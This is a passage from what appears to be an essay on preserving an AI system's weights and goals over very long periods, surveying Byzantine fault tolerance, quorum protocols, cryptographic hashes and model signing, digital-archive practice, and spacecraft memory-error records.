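All these schemes assume that working processors receive the same input. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), point out that each input comes from a single device, such as a clock or a radar, and that a broken device can send different values to different computers. Even a working clock can give two computers different times if they read it just as it ticks over. A shared wire doesn't solve this, because a faulty device can put a borderline voltage on it that some computers read as 0 and others as 1.

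Suppose three replicas of an AI system vote on a proposal, and each follows the majority of the votes it sees. Replicas A and B work properly but have received slightly different data, so A votes "allow" and B votes "refuse". Replica C is faulty and sends "allow" to A and "refuse" to B. A counts two votes to one for allowing the proposal and B counts two to one against, so the two working replicas act in opposite ways.

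A *Byzantine fault* is a fault in which a component may behave arbitrarily, including sending different things to different recipients. The name comes from a puzzle that Lamport and his co-authors used to state the problem. Generals of the Byzantine army have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

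- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order
- if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent

With three generals and one traitor, no procedure works. Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose that the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order. Lieutenant 1 hears the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow his order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

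Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal reasoning like this, because equally plausible arguments have "proved" false results. They cite an earlier paper for the rigorous proof.

Coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals, which follows from the case of three. Suppose some procedure let 3*f* generals cope with *f* traitors. Then three generals could use it by each playing the parts of *f* generals. If one were a traitor, he would control only *f* parts, so the procedure would still work. But three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so no such procedure exists.

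The same limit applies when replicas need only roughly equal numbers rather than identical ones. Lamport and his co-authors show this for loyal generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

If one of four generals is a traitor, the loyal ones can still agree on an order. The commander sends his order to the three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has the true order twice, once from the commander and once from the other loyal lieutenant. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three orders, so they make the same choice. Lamport's later account of the paper credits Shostak with the original four-computer method and Pease with its generalisation.

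The general method repeats this exchange within smaller and smaller groups. It takes 9 messages to handle one traitor among four generals, 156 for two among seven, and 3,609 for three among ten.

If nobody can forge a signature, the loyal generals can reach agreement despite any number of traitors. Lieutenants can expose a treacherous commander who signs both "attack" and "retreat" by comparing the two orders, and can then apply the same fallback rule, such as retreating.

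All of this guarantees only that the working computers use the same input, not that the input is right. If the only radar is broken, every working computer will use its wrong reading. Important inputs therefore need several independent sensors.

### Quorums

The solution with signatures relies on timing, because a general must be able to tell that no more messages are coming. On a real network, messages can be late, and the minimum is then 3*f* + 1 again, even with signatures.

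Suppose three replicas hold a signed rulebook, and the operator replaces version 1 with version 2. One replica might be broken, so the operator can't wait for all three to confirm the change. A and B confirm it, while C's copy of version 2 is still on its way. A reader then asks for the rulebook and gets replies from B and C. If B is faulty and returns version 1, both replies contain the old version, and the reader can't tell that version 2 exists.

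With four replicas, the operator waits for three confirmations, say from A, B and C, and the reader waits for three replies, say from B, C and D. The two groups share B and C, and at most one of those is faulty. The reader therefore gets version 2 from at least one of them and accepts it as the latest version with a valid signature.

A group large enough to confirm a decision is a *quorum*. With 3*f* + 1 replicas and quorums of 2*f* + 1, any two quorums share at least

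(2*f* + 1) + (2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1

replicas. At most *f* of these are faulty, so at least one works properly. Because the other *f* replicas may never answer, 2*f* + 1 is also the largest group that anyone can safely wait for.

Data that never changes, such as an archive of an AI's original weights, needs fewer replicas. If every working replica already has the same file, 2*f* + 1 replicas are enough, because a reader can wait for *f* + 1 identical replies, at least one of which comes from a working replica. An institution needs the larger number when its replicas have to make decisions or record changes, such as amendments to the goal or new entries in a log of rulings.

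### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Early solutions were too slow for everyday use or assumed limits on message delay that an attacker could break. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented a protocol that avoided both problems. A replicated file service built with it ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one.

This example has four replicas, A to D, of which at most one is faulty. A is the *primary*, the replica that puts requests in order. D has failed and sends nothing. When a client, meaning whoever uses the service, sends a request to A, the protocol runs in three phases, described in the paper's section *The Algorithm*.

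In the *pre-prepare* phase, A gives the request the next free number, say 57, and sends the number and a short fingerprint of the request to the other replicas. A replica accepts this assignment only if it has not already accepted a different request as number 57 from the same primary.

In the *prepare* phase, B and C each tell all the others that they have accepted the request as number 57. A replica counts the request as prepared once it has the pre-prepare message and two matching prepare messages, which can include its own. A, B and C all reach that point without D. No other request can be prepared as number 57 under this primary, because it would need its own quorum. The two quorums would share a working replica, and a working replica accepts only one request under each number from the same primary.

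In the *commit* phase, every replica that has prepared the request sends a commit message to the others. Once a replica has three commit messages, including its own, it carries out request 57 as soon as it has finished all earlier requests. Without this phase, A might fail when only B had prepared the request, and a new primary might not learn of it and might give number 57 to a different request. Once a replica has three commit messages, a quorum has prepared the request, so any quorum that the new primary consults includes a working replica that can report it.

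The replicas then send their results to the client, which accepts a result once two replicas have returned it, since at most one replica can be faulty.

The backups start a timer when a request arrives. If the timer runs out before they have carried out the request, they appoint the next replica in a fixed rotation as primary. They double the waiting time after each unsuccessful change of primary, so that a slow network doesn't keep causing new ones. Faulty replicas can be primary at most *f* times in a row.

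If all *n* replicas are working, the three phases take 2*n*(*n* − 1) messages. That is 24 messages for four replicas and 19,800 for a hundred, which is a strong reason to keep the group small.

The basic protocol fails if more than *f* replicas ever become faulty, which over thousands of years is certain to happen. Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), therefore added a procedure that restores each replica regularly, even if nobody suspects a fault. The system can then survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that no more than *f* replicas become faulty within a short window, which can be a few minutes. If each replica fails once a year on average, independently of the others, and the window is ten minutes, the expected lifetimes are roughly as follows:

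| Faults tolerated in one window | Replicas | Average time until too many fail together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4,400 years |
| 2 | 7 | 26 million years |
| 3 | 10 | 170 billion years |

These lifetimes hold only if replicas fail independently, and Castro and Liskov warn that their protocol can't mask a software error that occurs at all replicas at once. They recommend giving replicas different locations, administrators and configurations and, if possible, different programs that provide the same service. An institution preserving an AI's goal can vary everything except the weights, which must be the same in every replica. If training has left a flaw in the weights, all the replicas will share it, and voting among them won't correct it.

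### What no protocol can promise

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus among a group of computers, even if every message eventually arrives and at most one computer stops. *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, a set of University of Rochester slides on the proof, lists three requirements for consensus among computers that each begin by proposing a value. Every working computer must decide in finite time, all of them must decide on the same value, and that value must be one that a working computer proposed.

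The other computers can't tell a stopped computer from a slow one. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without it, its delayed message may contain the deciding vote. The proof first shows that at least one starting position leaves both outcomes possible. It then shows that from any undecided position, some order of message deliveries leads to another undecided one. Unlucky or malicious message timing can therefore keep the group undecided forever.

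The theorem rules out a guarantee of agreement, but real networks rarely have the delays that would prevent it. Castro and Liskov deal with this limit by separating two properties. *Safety* means that the working replicas never act on conflicting decisions, and the protocol ensures this however late messages are. *Liveness* means that clients eventually get an answer, which requires that message delays do not indefinitely keep growing faster than the protocol's waiting times. If an attacker blocks the network, the group may stop answering, but it will not give a wrong answer, and it resumes when the attack ends.

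For preserving a goal, delay is better than disagreement. An institution that has to last a million years can usually tolerate a month of indecision, whereas two halves that had each adopted a different amendment might never reunite. But delay can still do harm, because an attacker who could stop the guardians of a constitution from deciding anything could thwart their goal without changing it.

### Replicas must give the same answer

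The protocol requires all replicas to start in the same state and to be *deterministic*, meaning that the same operation in the same state always gives the same result. Otherwise two working replicas could return different results, and the client might never receive enough matching ones.

Even a simple file service breaks this rule if each replica records when a file last changed by reading its own clock. In Castro and Liskov's solution, the primary proposes a time, and the replicas agree on it together with the request. The other replicas must be able to check the proposed value, because a faulty primary could send the same wrong time to everyone. For values that the replicas must choose jointly, Castro and Liskov suggest an extra phase in which the primary collects proposals from 2*f* + 1 replicas, and every replica then computes the same value from those proposals, such as their median.

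AI systems raise the same difficulty in a worse form. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so its replicas would have to use the same random numbers. If the primary chose those numbers alone, an attacker who controlled it could try one set after another until the model gave the ruling he wanted. The replicas also have to do the arithmetic identically, which does not always happen in practice. Running different programs on different hardware, as is advised to make shared failures rarer, makes identical results harder to get.

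Replicas must also learn the same things in the same order to remain replicas. If an institution's AI systems work in different places and learn from different experiences, they are related minds, not replicas, and the proofs about replicas do not apply to them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a looser kind of vote for this situation, in which many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently and the majority decides. This cancels out effectively random changes of goal. But if all the systems learn something that shifts their judgement in the same direction, the majority shifts with them.

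### Distance

Every phase of the protocol takes at least as long as light needs to travel between the replicas. For replicas on opposite sides of the Earth, that is about 0.07 seconds, so three phases take at least 0.2 seconds. Between Earth and Mars at their farthest, a single phase takes at least about 22 minutes.

To survive the loss of a whole star system, an institution would have to put its replicas around at least four stars, so no quorum could form without messages between stars. The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.25 light-years away. At that spacing, the three phases take at least 12.7 years, and the client's request and the replies may add more. No protocol could avoid the delay altogether, because replicas must exchange messages to agree on anything new.

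Distance also makes repair slower. A damaged site would need at least 8.5 years to request and receive a good copy of the current state from another star. Suppose each of four sites fails once in 10,000 years on average, independently of the others. Two sites would be down together about once in 440 billion years if repairs took ten minutes, but about once in a million years if they took 8.5 years. Seven sites, which can tolerate two failures at a time, would be much more reliable.

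The timers also have to be longer. The backups cannot suspect a silent primary until its messages have had time to arrive, so a failed primary could hold up a decision for decades. In practice, each star system would have to handle urgent matters with a local group of replicas and leave only rare questions, such as amendments, to a vote between systems. Between those votes, each local group would keep learning and ruling on new cases without the others.

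## Hash checks and the experience of digital archives

A machine has to detect damage to a copy before it can repair it. Comparing copies can reveal damage, but a site with a single copy has nothing to compare it with, and if one of the five sites in Finnveden's scheme is missing, the other four can split two against two. A *cryptographic hash* solves both problems. It is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes, so a site that has the correct fingerprint can check its own copy.

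### How a fingerprint exposes damage

SHA-256, which the US government published as a standard in 2001, cuts a file into 512-bit blocks and starts from a fixed 256-bit number. It mixes the first block into that number through 64 rounds of additions, shifts and logical operations, then mixes the second block into the result, and so on to the end of the file. The final 256-bit number is the file's fingerprint, which takes up 32 bytes whether the file is a single word or the weights of a large AI model.

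The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only one bit in ASCII.

There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one. But a random fault in effect gives the file a random 256-bit fingerprint, and the chance that this matches the old one is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. If a machine checked a trillion damaged files every second for a billion years, the chance that it would pass even one would be about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹.

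This figure has a weaker basis than the results of coding theory. Hamming's code provably repairs any single bit flip, but nobody has proved that SHA-256 behaves like a random function. Cryptographers trust it because they have tried and failed to break it for 25 years.

A fingerprint also reveals mistakes made during error correction. If three bits flip and Hamming's code makes a wrong repair, the file's fingerprint will no longer match.

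### Finding the damaged block

A single fingerprint for a two-terabyte file can show that the file is damaged but not where. A tree of fingerprints, called a *Merkle tree*, helps locate the damage. For a file with four blocks, A, B, C and D, the program computes a fingerprint for each block, one for A's and B's fingerprints joined together, another for C's and D's, and finally a top fingerprint for those last two.

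If C is damaged, the top fingerprint is wrong. One level down, only the CD fingerprint is wrong, so the fault is in the second half. Below that, only C's fingerprint is wrong. A two-terabyte file cut into one-megabyte blocks has two million blocks, but its tree has only 21 levels above them, so two sites can locate one bad block by comparing at most 43 fingerprints. The damaged site then fetches one megabyte instead of two terabytes. The whole tree takes up about 128 megabytes, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the file's size.

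A site has to protect only the 32-byte fingerprint at the top of the tree. It can get the other fingerprints and the missing block from a stranger, because false data would not produce the right fingerprint at the top. Majority voting needs more good copies than bad ones, but with a trusted top fingerprint, one good copy of each block is enough.

### What a hash cannot do

A hash repairs nothing. If every copy of a block is bad, the fingerprint can only confirm the loss.

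A hash check also treats a harmless change like a harmful one. Operators often convert weights to a more compact format, for example by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, and over centuries they would have to convert them repeatedly for new machines. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, converted one set of weights into four compact formats on an Apple computer and on a Linux computer. In three of the four formats, the two machines produced different files, because one processor rounded once and the other rounded twice when multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The two versions of one format had completely different hashes but predicted text equally well, scoring 10.750 and 10.744 on a standard measure, a gap too small to tell from chance.

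An institution could instead accept any file that is close enough to the expected one. Liu and Tsai tested a statistical check of this kind. It distinguished random tampering from ordinary rounding differences only when the tampering affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, and it missed a small, targeted edit. Targeted edits are the main worry for an institution guarding a goal, so the safe course is to keep the original weights, record exactly how the conversion works, and repeat it whenever someone doubts the result.

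Repeating a conversion can be hard. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded converted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and found that none came with a full record of the software environment that produced it. They then tried to recreate eight of the files. They succeeded with one using only what the publisher had disclosed, and with seven after working out two missing details. They could not recreate the eighth, which came from an older release of the conversion software, with any of the six set-ups they tried.

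The last weakness is that the check will pass if an attacker replaces both the weights and the recorded fingerprint. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* (Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues, 2005) points out that a fingerprint is itself a string of bits that somebody has to preserve, ideally in a different system from the one it checks, and that this other system needs checking too. A large archive has a fingerprint for every item, and the paper suggests that printing them all on acid-free paper would make them too slow to look up. An institution protecting one set of weights has an easier task, because it could carve its single 64-character fingerprint in stone in a hundred cities.

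### Signing the weights of AI models

Today's AI companies mostly rely on digital signatures to protect the reference value. A publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key made it. An attacker who changes the weights then also has to steal the key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, issued a common format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the publisher lists every file in a model with its hash and signs the whole list. The signature sits in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model. To verify a model, a user checks the signature on the list, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk, and compares them with the list.

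The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommended the format a few months later. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) adds that for extremely large models the publisher can hash portions of each file separately and compute a single root hash for the whole model, a method close to a hash tree. It advises publishers to sign as early as possible, so that an insider cannot alter the weights between training and release, and users to verify as late as possible, ideally just before they load the model into memory. The check does not detect bits that flip in memory after that.

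Secret keys can leak, and a thief could then sign altered weights. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid long-lived keys. The training program proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, so anyone can verify the model long after the certificate has expired. The log also records any model that an insider signs in the company's name. For this to work over centuries, somebody has to preserve the log.

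Some publishers have begun to sign their models. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its own catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF says the signing format has also been built into Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. IBM signs its Granite models, although its *Signature verification* page calls the feature experimental. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators who download models to run them still have to set up verification by hand. Hashing is also slow. A processor that hashes a gigabyte per second needs 33 minutes for two terabytes, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes moving the work to graphics chips because checking at every stage on ordinary processors is impractical.

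A signature shows who signed a file and that the file has not changed since. CoSAI notes that it does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It does not guarantee the model's goals either. The signature also does not cover a converted version of the model. Whoever converts the model can sign the result, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can sign a sabotaged file just as validly.

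### When hash functions wear out

Hash functions lose their value when mathematicians find shortcuts for matching fingerprints. Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992, and by 2004 researchers could produce two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint. SHA-1 dates from 1995. Cryptographers described a shortcut for it in 2005, and in 2017 a team from Google and a Dutch research institute published two different documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

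These breaks let an attacker create two files with the same fingerprint. Making a new file that matches an existing file's fingerprint is much harder, and nobody has published a practical way to do it even for MD5. An old MD5 fingerprint therefore still detects accidental damage, but it no longer protects against a dishonest author. With a broken hash function, a developer could prepare two sets of weights with the same fingerprint, submit the harmless one for approval, and swap in the other a century later without failing the fingerprint check.

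Archives deal with this by replacing the hash function before it fails. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the first four steps below. The fifth is for archives that must prove dates to outsiders. It uses a *timestamp*, a signed statement from an independent service that a certain fingerprint existed at a certain time.

1. Choose a new hash function while the old one is still sound.
2. Check every copy against its old fingerprint, and replace any copy that fails.
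3. Compute the new fingerprint from a copy that passed.
4. Add the new fingerprint to the file's list, and keep the old ones.
5. Obtain a timestamp that covers the new fingerprint together with all the earlier records.

The archive has to finish these steps before the old function fails. Otherwise a forged file could pass the check in step 2, and the new fingerprint would certify the forgery. The timestamp lets later generations confirm that the archive acted in time. Timestamps also become less reliable over time, because they depend on signatures. If only the signature method is in danger, the archive can get a new timestamp for the old one without reading the file again.

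Nobody knows in advance when a hash function will be broken, and an attacker who breaks one may keep the method secret. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that checks may be worthless between a break and its publication. They describe how Florida's digital archive computed two different hashes for each file, so that secretly breaking one function would not be enough to defeat the checks.

Each renewal depends on the one before, so a single bad renewal can invalidate all later ones. An archive that renewed every 20 years would do so 50 times in a thousand years and 50,000 times in a million. To keep the total risk over a million years below 1%, the chance of certifying the wrong file would have to be below about 2 in 10 million per renewal. Renewals may become less frequent, since SHA-256 has already outlasted SHA-1 and still has no known practical weakness. But the million-year claim depends on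 a long series of correct human or machine decisions as well as on arithmetic.

### Libraries that vote

Another approach does not rely on old fingerprints. In 1999, Stanford University's libraries began LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") to preserve academic journals published on the web. Each participating library collects its own copy from the publisher's website and keeps it on its own machine. In 2005, the number of libraries holding a copy ranged from 6 to more than 80, depending on the journal.

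The libraries' machines regularly compute and exchange fresh fingerprints of their copies. A machine whose copy differs from the consensus fetches a good one from the publisher or, if the publisher no longer offers it, from another library. Because the fingerprints are new each time, the libraries have to preserve only the journals, and a break in the hash function does less harm.

To rewrite an article, an attacker must change the great majority of the copies within a short period. The designers made that harder by limiting how fast the system works. Rosenthal and colleagues call this strategy "sloth" and argue that fast systems tend to fail fast, while slow failure gives people time to react.

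Voting among libraries shows whether a copy matches the others, but not whether it matches the original. If most of the copies had been wrong from the start, the machines would overwrite the good ones. A stored hash can show whether a copy matches the original, but the check fails if someone tampers with the hash. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that a system using both methods would be safer than one using either alone. The same would hold for the guardians of an AI's goal, because if they compared their weights only with one another, a change that reached most of them would become the new standard.

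When a LOCKSS library converts a journal to a new format, its copy no longer matches the others, and the libraries have to reach consensus again. LOCKSS therefore preserves only the original and converts it when a reader asks. All the archives that Rosenthal and colleagues knew of kept the original, and some kept the converted version as well. Liu and Tsai's results also support keeping the original when weights are converted.

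### How many copies, and how often to check them

David Rosenthal, one of the engineers who built LOCKSS, says the system needs at least about seven copies to be reasonably safe, an estimate "based on experience, not on data". He has complained that people quote the number as if it applied to every archive. In his view, nobody can calculate the right number, because the threats that destroy the most data are the hardest to model and people who lose data tend to hide what happened. He therefore thinks estimates from models are too low.

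The number of copies needed also depends on the threat. Rosenthal gives the example of the US government's old practice of sending printed documents to libraries across the country. When officials wanted to recall a volume, they had to write to many librarians, some of whom would probably publicise the request or hide a copy. Seven copies might be plenty to protect against failing disks, but a government could put pressure on all seven custodians.

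Computer simulations can show how the number of copies trades off against the frequency of checks. *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies* (Altman and Landau, 2019) simulated a collection of 10,000 documents exposed to disk errors, power and cooling faults, the closure of the companies storing it, and shocks that hit several companies at once. A document counted as lost once every copy had at least one error. Without regular checks and repairs, no reasonable number of copies prevented significant losses over a long period. Three copies with a yearly check did better than five without.

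Suppose each copy is held by a different storage company, each company has a 50% chance of closing in any ten years, and nobody replaces lost copies. Each copy then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving a century, so an archive would need about 4,700 copies for a 99% chance that at least one survives. For two centuries it would need almost five million, because each extra decade doubles the number. If the archive instead replaced lost copies once a year, five copies would give it about a 99.99% chance of lasting a century and a 99.97% chance of lasting two.

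In Altman and Landau's simulations, five copies checked yearly also lasted a century with little or no loss, whatever the quality of the disks, as long as the companies storing them were stable. The scheme began to fail when the companies had half-lives of less than eight to ten years. Altman and Landau think that longer half-lives are optimistic, since studies put the half-life of firms at no more than a decade. The remedy is to add copies and, above all, to check more often. Frequent checks take little work, because a few test documents are enough to find out whether a company still has the collection.

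Shocks are harder to survive. When a single event could wipe out two companies, even seven copies with quarterly checks were not safe, though weekly checks largely solved the problem. When an event could wipe out three, nine copies with monthly checks could still lose everything, and keeping the collection reasonably safe took about eight copies with weekly checks. Altman and Landau (2024) reached the same conclusions in the revised journal version.

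If an archive checks a new random tenth of its documents every month, about 35% will still be unchecked after ten months, whereas checking a tenth each month in order would cover them all.

The checkers may themselves be faulty or hostile. Altman and Landau apply the Byzantine limit, which requires 3*f* + 1 copies to tolerate *f* faulty or hostile ones, and so recommend seven copies if an enemy might control two. If a shock could destroy another three, they recommend ten, so that seven remain.

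Altman and Landau could find little sound data on how often disks corrupt documents, so they simulated a wide range of rates. This deals with uncertainty about disks, but the results still depend on the kinds of shock they included. The simulations are good evidence that checking matters more than the number of copies, but weaker evidence that any particular number of copies is enough.

Rosenthal (2008) observes in *Bit Preservation* that data is safer with more copies, more independence between them and more frequent checks, and that all three become harder to afford as collections grow. His standard example is a petabyte kept for a century. A set of AI weights is hundreds of times smaller, so an institution could afford many independent copies and frequent checks. LOCKSS found that many cheap copies can be more reliable than a few expensive ones. In 2005 a cheap disk had a 7% chance of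 failing within five years and an expensive one 3%, but the expensive disk cost 14 times as much per gigabyte. If failures are independent, the chance that two cheap disks both fail within five years is only 0.5%.

Work on digital archives also contradicts the assumption in *AGI and Lock-in* that large faults will be easy to notice. Altman and Landau assume that the loss of a whole server is usually silent, because a library learns of it only when it asks for its documents. Which assumption fits an AI depends on how the institution uses the weights. It would notice at once if the systems that ran its daily business disappeared. But if it reloads an original only once a decade, to check that its successors are still faithful, it might not learn of a loss until the next check.

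### Threats other than bit errors

Rosenthal and colleagues list 13 threats that an archive should plan for, only some of which are failures of disks and other hardware. The table below groups several of the others with the defences that archives use.

| Threat | Example | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | An administrator overwrites the wrong files | Separate administrators, with no shared password |
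| Software | A bug in the repair program damages good copies | Different programs at different sites |
| Attackers and insiders | An employee alters a record | Many independent custodians, limits on the speed of changes |
| Money | A budget cut stops payments for power and staff | Several independent sources of funding |
| Organisations | The host goes bankrupt or changes its mission | A successor that has agreed to take over |
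| Formats | No working program can read the files | Open formats, conversion, or preserving the old program |

A loss of funding threatens digital records more than paper ones. A book can survive a decade of neglect on a shelf, but a server constantly needs electricity, repairs and staff. A wealthy institution without rivals, like the one Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine, would be safe from most budget cuts, but it would still need its employees or AI systems to keep doing the maintenance properly.

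Perfectly preserved bits are useless to someone who can't interpret their format. Blum and Beyer (2018), in *Achieving Digital Permanence*, compare this to Egyptian hieroglyphs, which remained visible on stone for centuries while nobody could read them. Altman and Landau suggest treating the programs that read a format like copies of a file, and regularly testing several independent ones on sample documents. They estimate that five such programs, tested at every major software release, should protect a format indefinitely, though they have little data on how often the programs fail. An AI's behaviour also depends on the program that runs its weights, so an institution that replaced that program would have to show that the new one gives the same results.

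Some defences against one threat do nothing against another. Blum and Beyer, writing about Google's experience, sort failures by cause, speed and extent into 20 types. In their examples, mirroring the data at a second site protects against an earthquake but not against a malicious or careless mass deletion, because the mirror repeats the deletion. To recover from that, the operator needs a log of past changes from which to rebuild the data. If an institution's sites automatically accept every update to its weights, one bad update can reach them all in the same way.

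Rosenthal and colleagues expect the threats to be highly correlated. Operators who are coping with a flood or a broken machine are more likely to make mistakes, and hardware faults put software into states that nobody tested. They warn that even small correlations can make the usual reliability estimates "wildly optimistic".

Little is known about how strong the correlations are in practice, partly because institutions tend to cover up their losses. Rosenthal and colleagues had heard informally of several incidents but could not cite them. They proposed that archives learn from each other's failures through a confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation, in which pilots can report near-accidents without punishment.

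## Bit flips recorded in spacecraft and in data centres

Archives tend to hide their losses, but space agencies have published detailed records of errors in their memory chips. Spacecraft are exposed to radiation that the atmosphere mostly blocks from reaching the ground, and nobody can replace their parts, so their operators have good reason to count flipped bits. Some operators of large data centres also publish counts. These records show how often bits flip and how often they flip together.

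### How a particle flips a bit

Most of a computer's working memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. SRAM, a faster and bulkier type, holds each bit in a small circuit that settles into one of two states. A fast charged particle that crosses a chip knocks electrons loose along its path. If enough of this freed charge collects in one memory cell, it changes the stored charge or tips the circuit into its other state. Engineers call this a *single-event upset*. The upset usually doesn't damage the chip, and the cell works normally once the machine rewrites the correct value.

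Whether a particle flips a bit depends on how much charge it frees per unit of path length. Heavy cosmic-ray nuclei free enough to do so. A proton frees too little to upset most chips directly, but it can strike a nucleus in the chip and produce fragments that free enough charge, as Yearby, Balikhin and Walker explain in *Single-event upsets in the Cluster and Double Star Digital Wave Processor instruments*.

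Galactic cosmic rays, one of three sources of the particles that flip bits in spacecraft, are fast nuclei from outside the solar system. The solar wind holds some of them back, so the steady background of bit flips falls when the Sun is active and rises when it is quiet. Yearby and colleagues followed the four European Cluster satellites for 11 years and found that this background varied by about 50% over the solar cycle.

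An active Sun also throws out bursts of protons. *Lessons Learned from Radiation Induced Effects on Solid State Recorders* (Ladbury, Poivey and colleagues, 2002), a NASA review updated in 2013, reports that five solar storms between January 1999 and June 2002 raised the daily number of bit flips on SeaStar, an Earth-observing satellite at 705 km. A solar storm raises the flip rate in every exposed spacecraft at once, so copies of a file in several satellites would not fail independently.

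The Earth's magnetic field traps other protons in belts around the planet, and the inner belt comes closest to the surface over the South Atlantic. On a typical day in July 2000, SeaStar had more than 80% of its upsets in that region, although it spent only 5% of its time there. The belt is much denser higher up, and bits in one type of memory chip flipped 20 to 30 times as often at 2,500 km as at 700 km.

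The atmosphere stops nearly all the original particles, but their collisions with air produce neutrons, some of which reach the ground. A neutron has no electric charge, so it flips bits the way most protons do, by hitting a nucleus in the chip.

### Counting flips in orbit

NASA's X-ray Timing Explorer (XTE) carried a recorder with 512 megabits of SRAM. In July 1996, at an altitude of 573 km, it averaged 250 upsets a day, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ per bit. By July 2002 the satellite had sunk to 520 km, where there are fewer trapped protons, and the average was 70 a day. The recorder used a Hamming code and scrubbed its memory every 25 minutes, which repaired all but about 0.4% of the upsets, so even in 1996 it lost only about one word a day. XTE's operators kept the software that ran the satellite in a separate, radiation-hardened memory, so these losses affected only scientific data.

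Each Cluster satellite carries an instrument with 786,432 bits of SRAM and no error-correcting hardware. Yearby and colleagues report about 0.25 bit flips a day per instrument. That count covers only the 165,800 bits that hold the program and its critical settings, because the instrument can't easily detect flips in the rest, which it uses to buffer data. The rate is therefore about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per bit per day. The true rate is probably a little higher, since the instrument counted simultaneous flips as one event and missed some during solar storms.

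At first, Cluster's engineers used checksums (simple fingerprints) only for the critical settings. They expected that a flip in the program itself would crash the instrument, which would then restart with a fresh copy. But many flips had no immediate effect, and some caused obscure malfunctions instead of a restart, so the engineers sent up a patch that checked the program too. This is another exception to the expectation in *AGI and Lock-in* that faults will tend to be obvious.

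Predictions of flip rates are rough. Cosmic rays flipped bits in Cluster's chips four times as often as a standard model predicted, and trapped protons did so nine times as often. An earlier version of the same chip, on the Chinese satellite Double Star, had flips only a third as often as Cluster's. Ladbury and colleagues compared predictions with flight records in 53 cases, and the prediction was too low in 13. On some missions, flip rates in chips of the same type differed by a factor of up to 12. An institution that used a laboratory measurement to decide how many copies to keep would need a wide margin.

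### One particle, several bits

The usual Hamming code can't repair two flips in the same word. Such double flips happen when two particles strike the word between scrubs or when one particle flips both bits. Engineers call either case a *multiple-bit upset*, but coding theory's simple formulas cover only the first.

Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested Einstein's general theory of relativity in 2004 and 2005, shows how misleading it can be to assume that bit flips are independent. Its computers stored data in 72-bit words, each with 64 data bits and 8 check bits. *A Comparative Look at MBU Hazard Analysis Techniques*, by Owens and Leveson, reports that each megabyte had roughly two single-bit upsets per day and was scanned in as little as ten seconds. If those flips were independent, two would hit the same word within ten seconds about once in 1.5 million years for each megabyte.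 The satellite recorded about 38 multiple-bit upsets in a mission of less than two years.

This happened because these chips stored the bits of each word side by side, so a particle crossing a chip at a shallow angle could pass through several cells of the same word. If the designers had put the bits of each word far apart, the same particle would have flipped one bit in each of several words, and the code would have repaired them all.

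Cassini, the NASA probe to Saturn, had the same problem for a less obvious reason. Its recorders stored 39-bit words, made up of 32 data bits and 7 check bits, on rows of five DRAM chips. Each chip stored four bits at a time, so the recorder needed two passes to write a word. The second pass used the next four cells in every chip, and each of those cells lay beside its counterpart from the first pass. A particle that flipped two neighbouring cells could therefore cause two errors in the same word. Ladbury and colleagues report about two uncorrectable errors a day, when the designers had expected virtually none. *In-flight observations of multiple-bit upset in DRAMs* (Swift and Guertin, 2000) reports that the total number of upsets was as predicted, so a test that checked only the flip rate would have passed the design.

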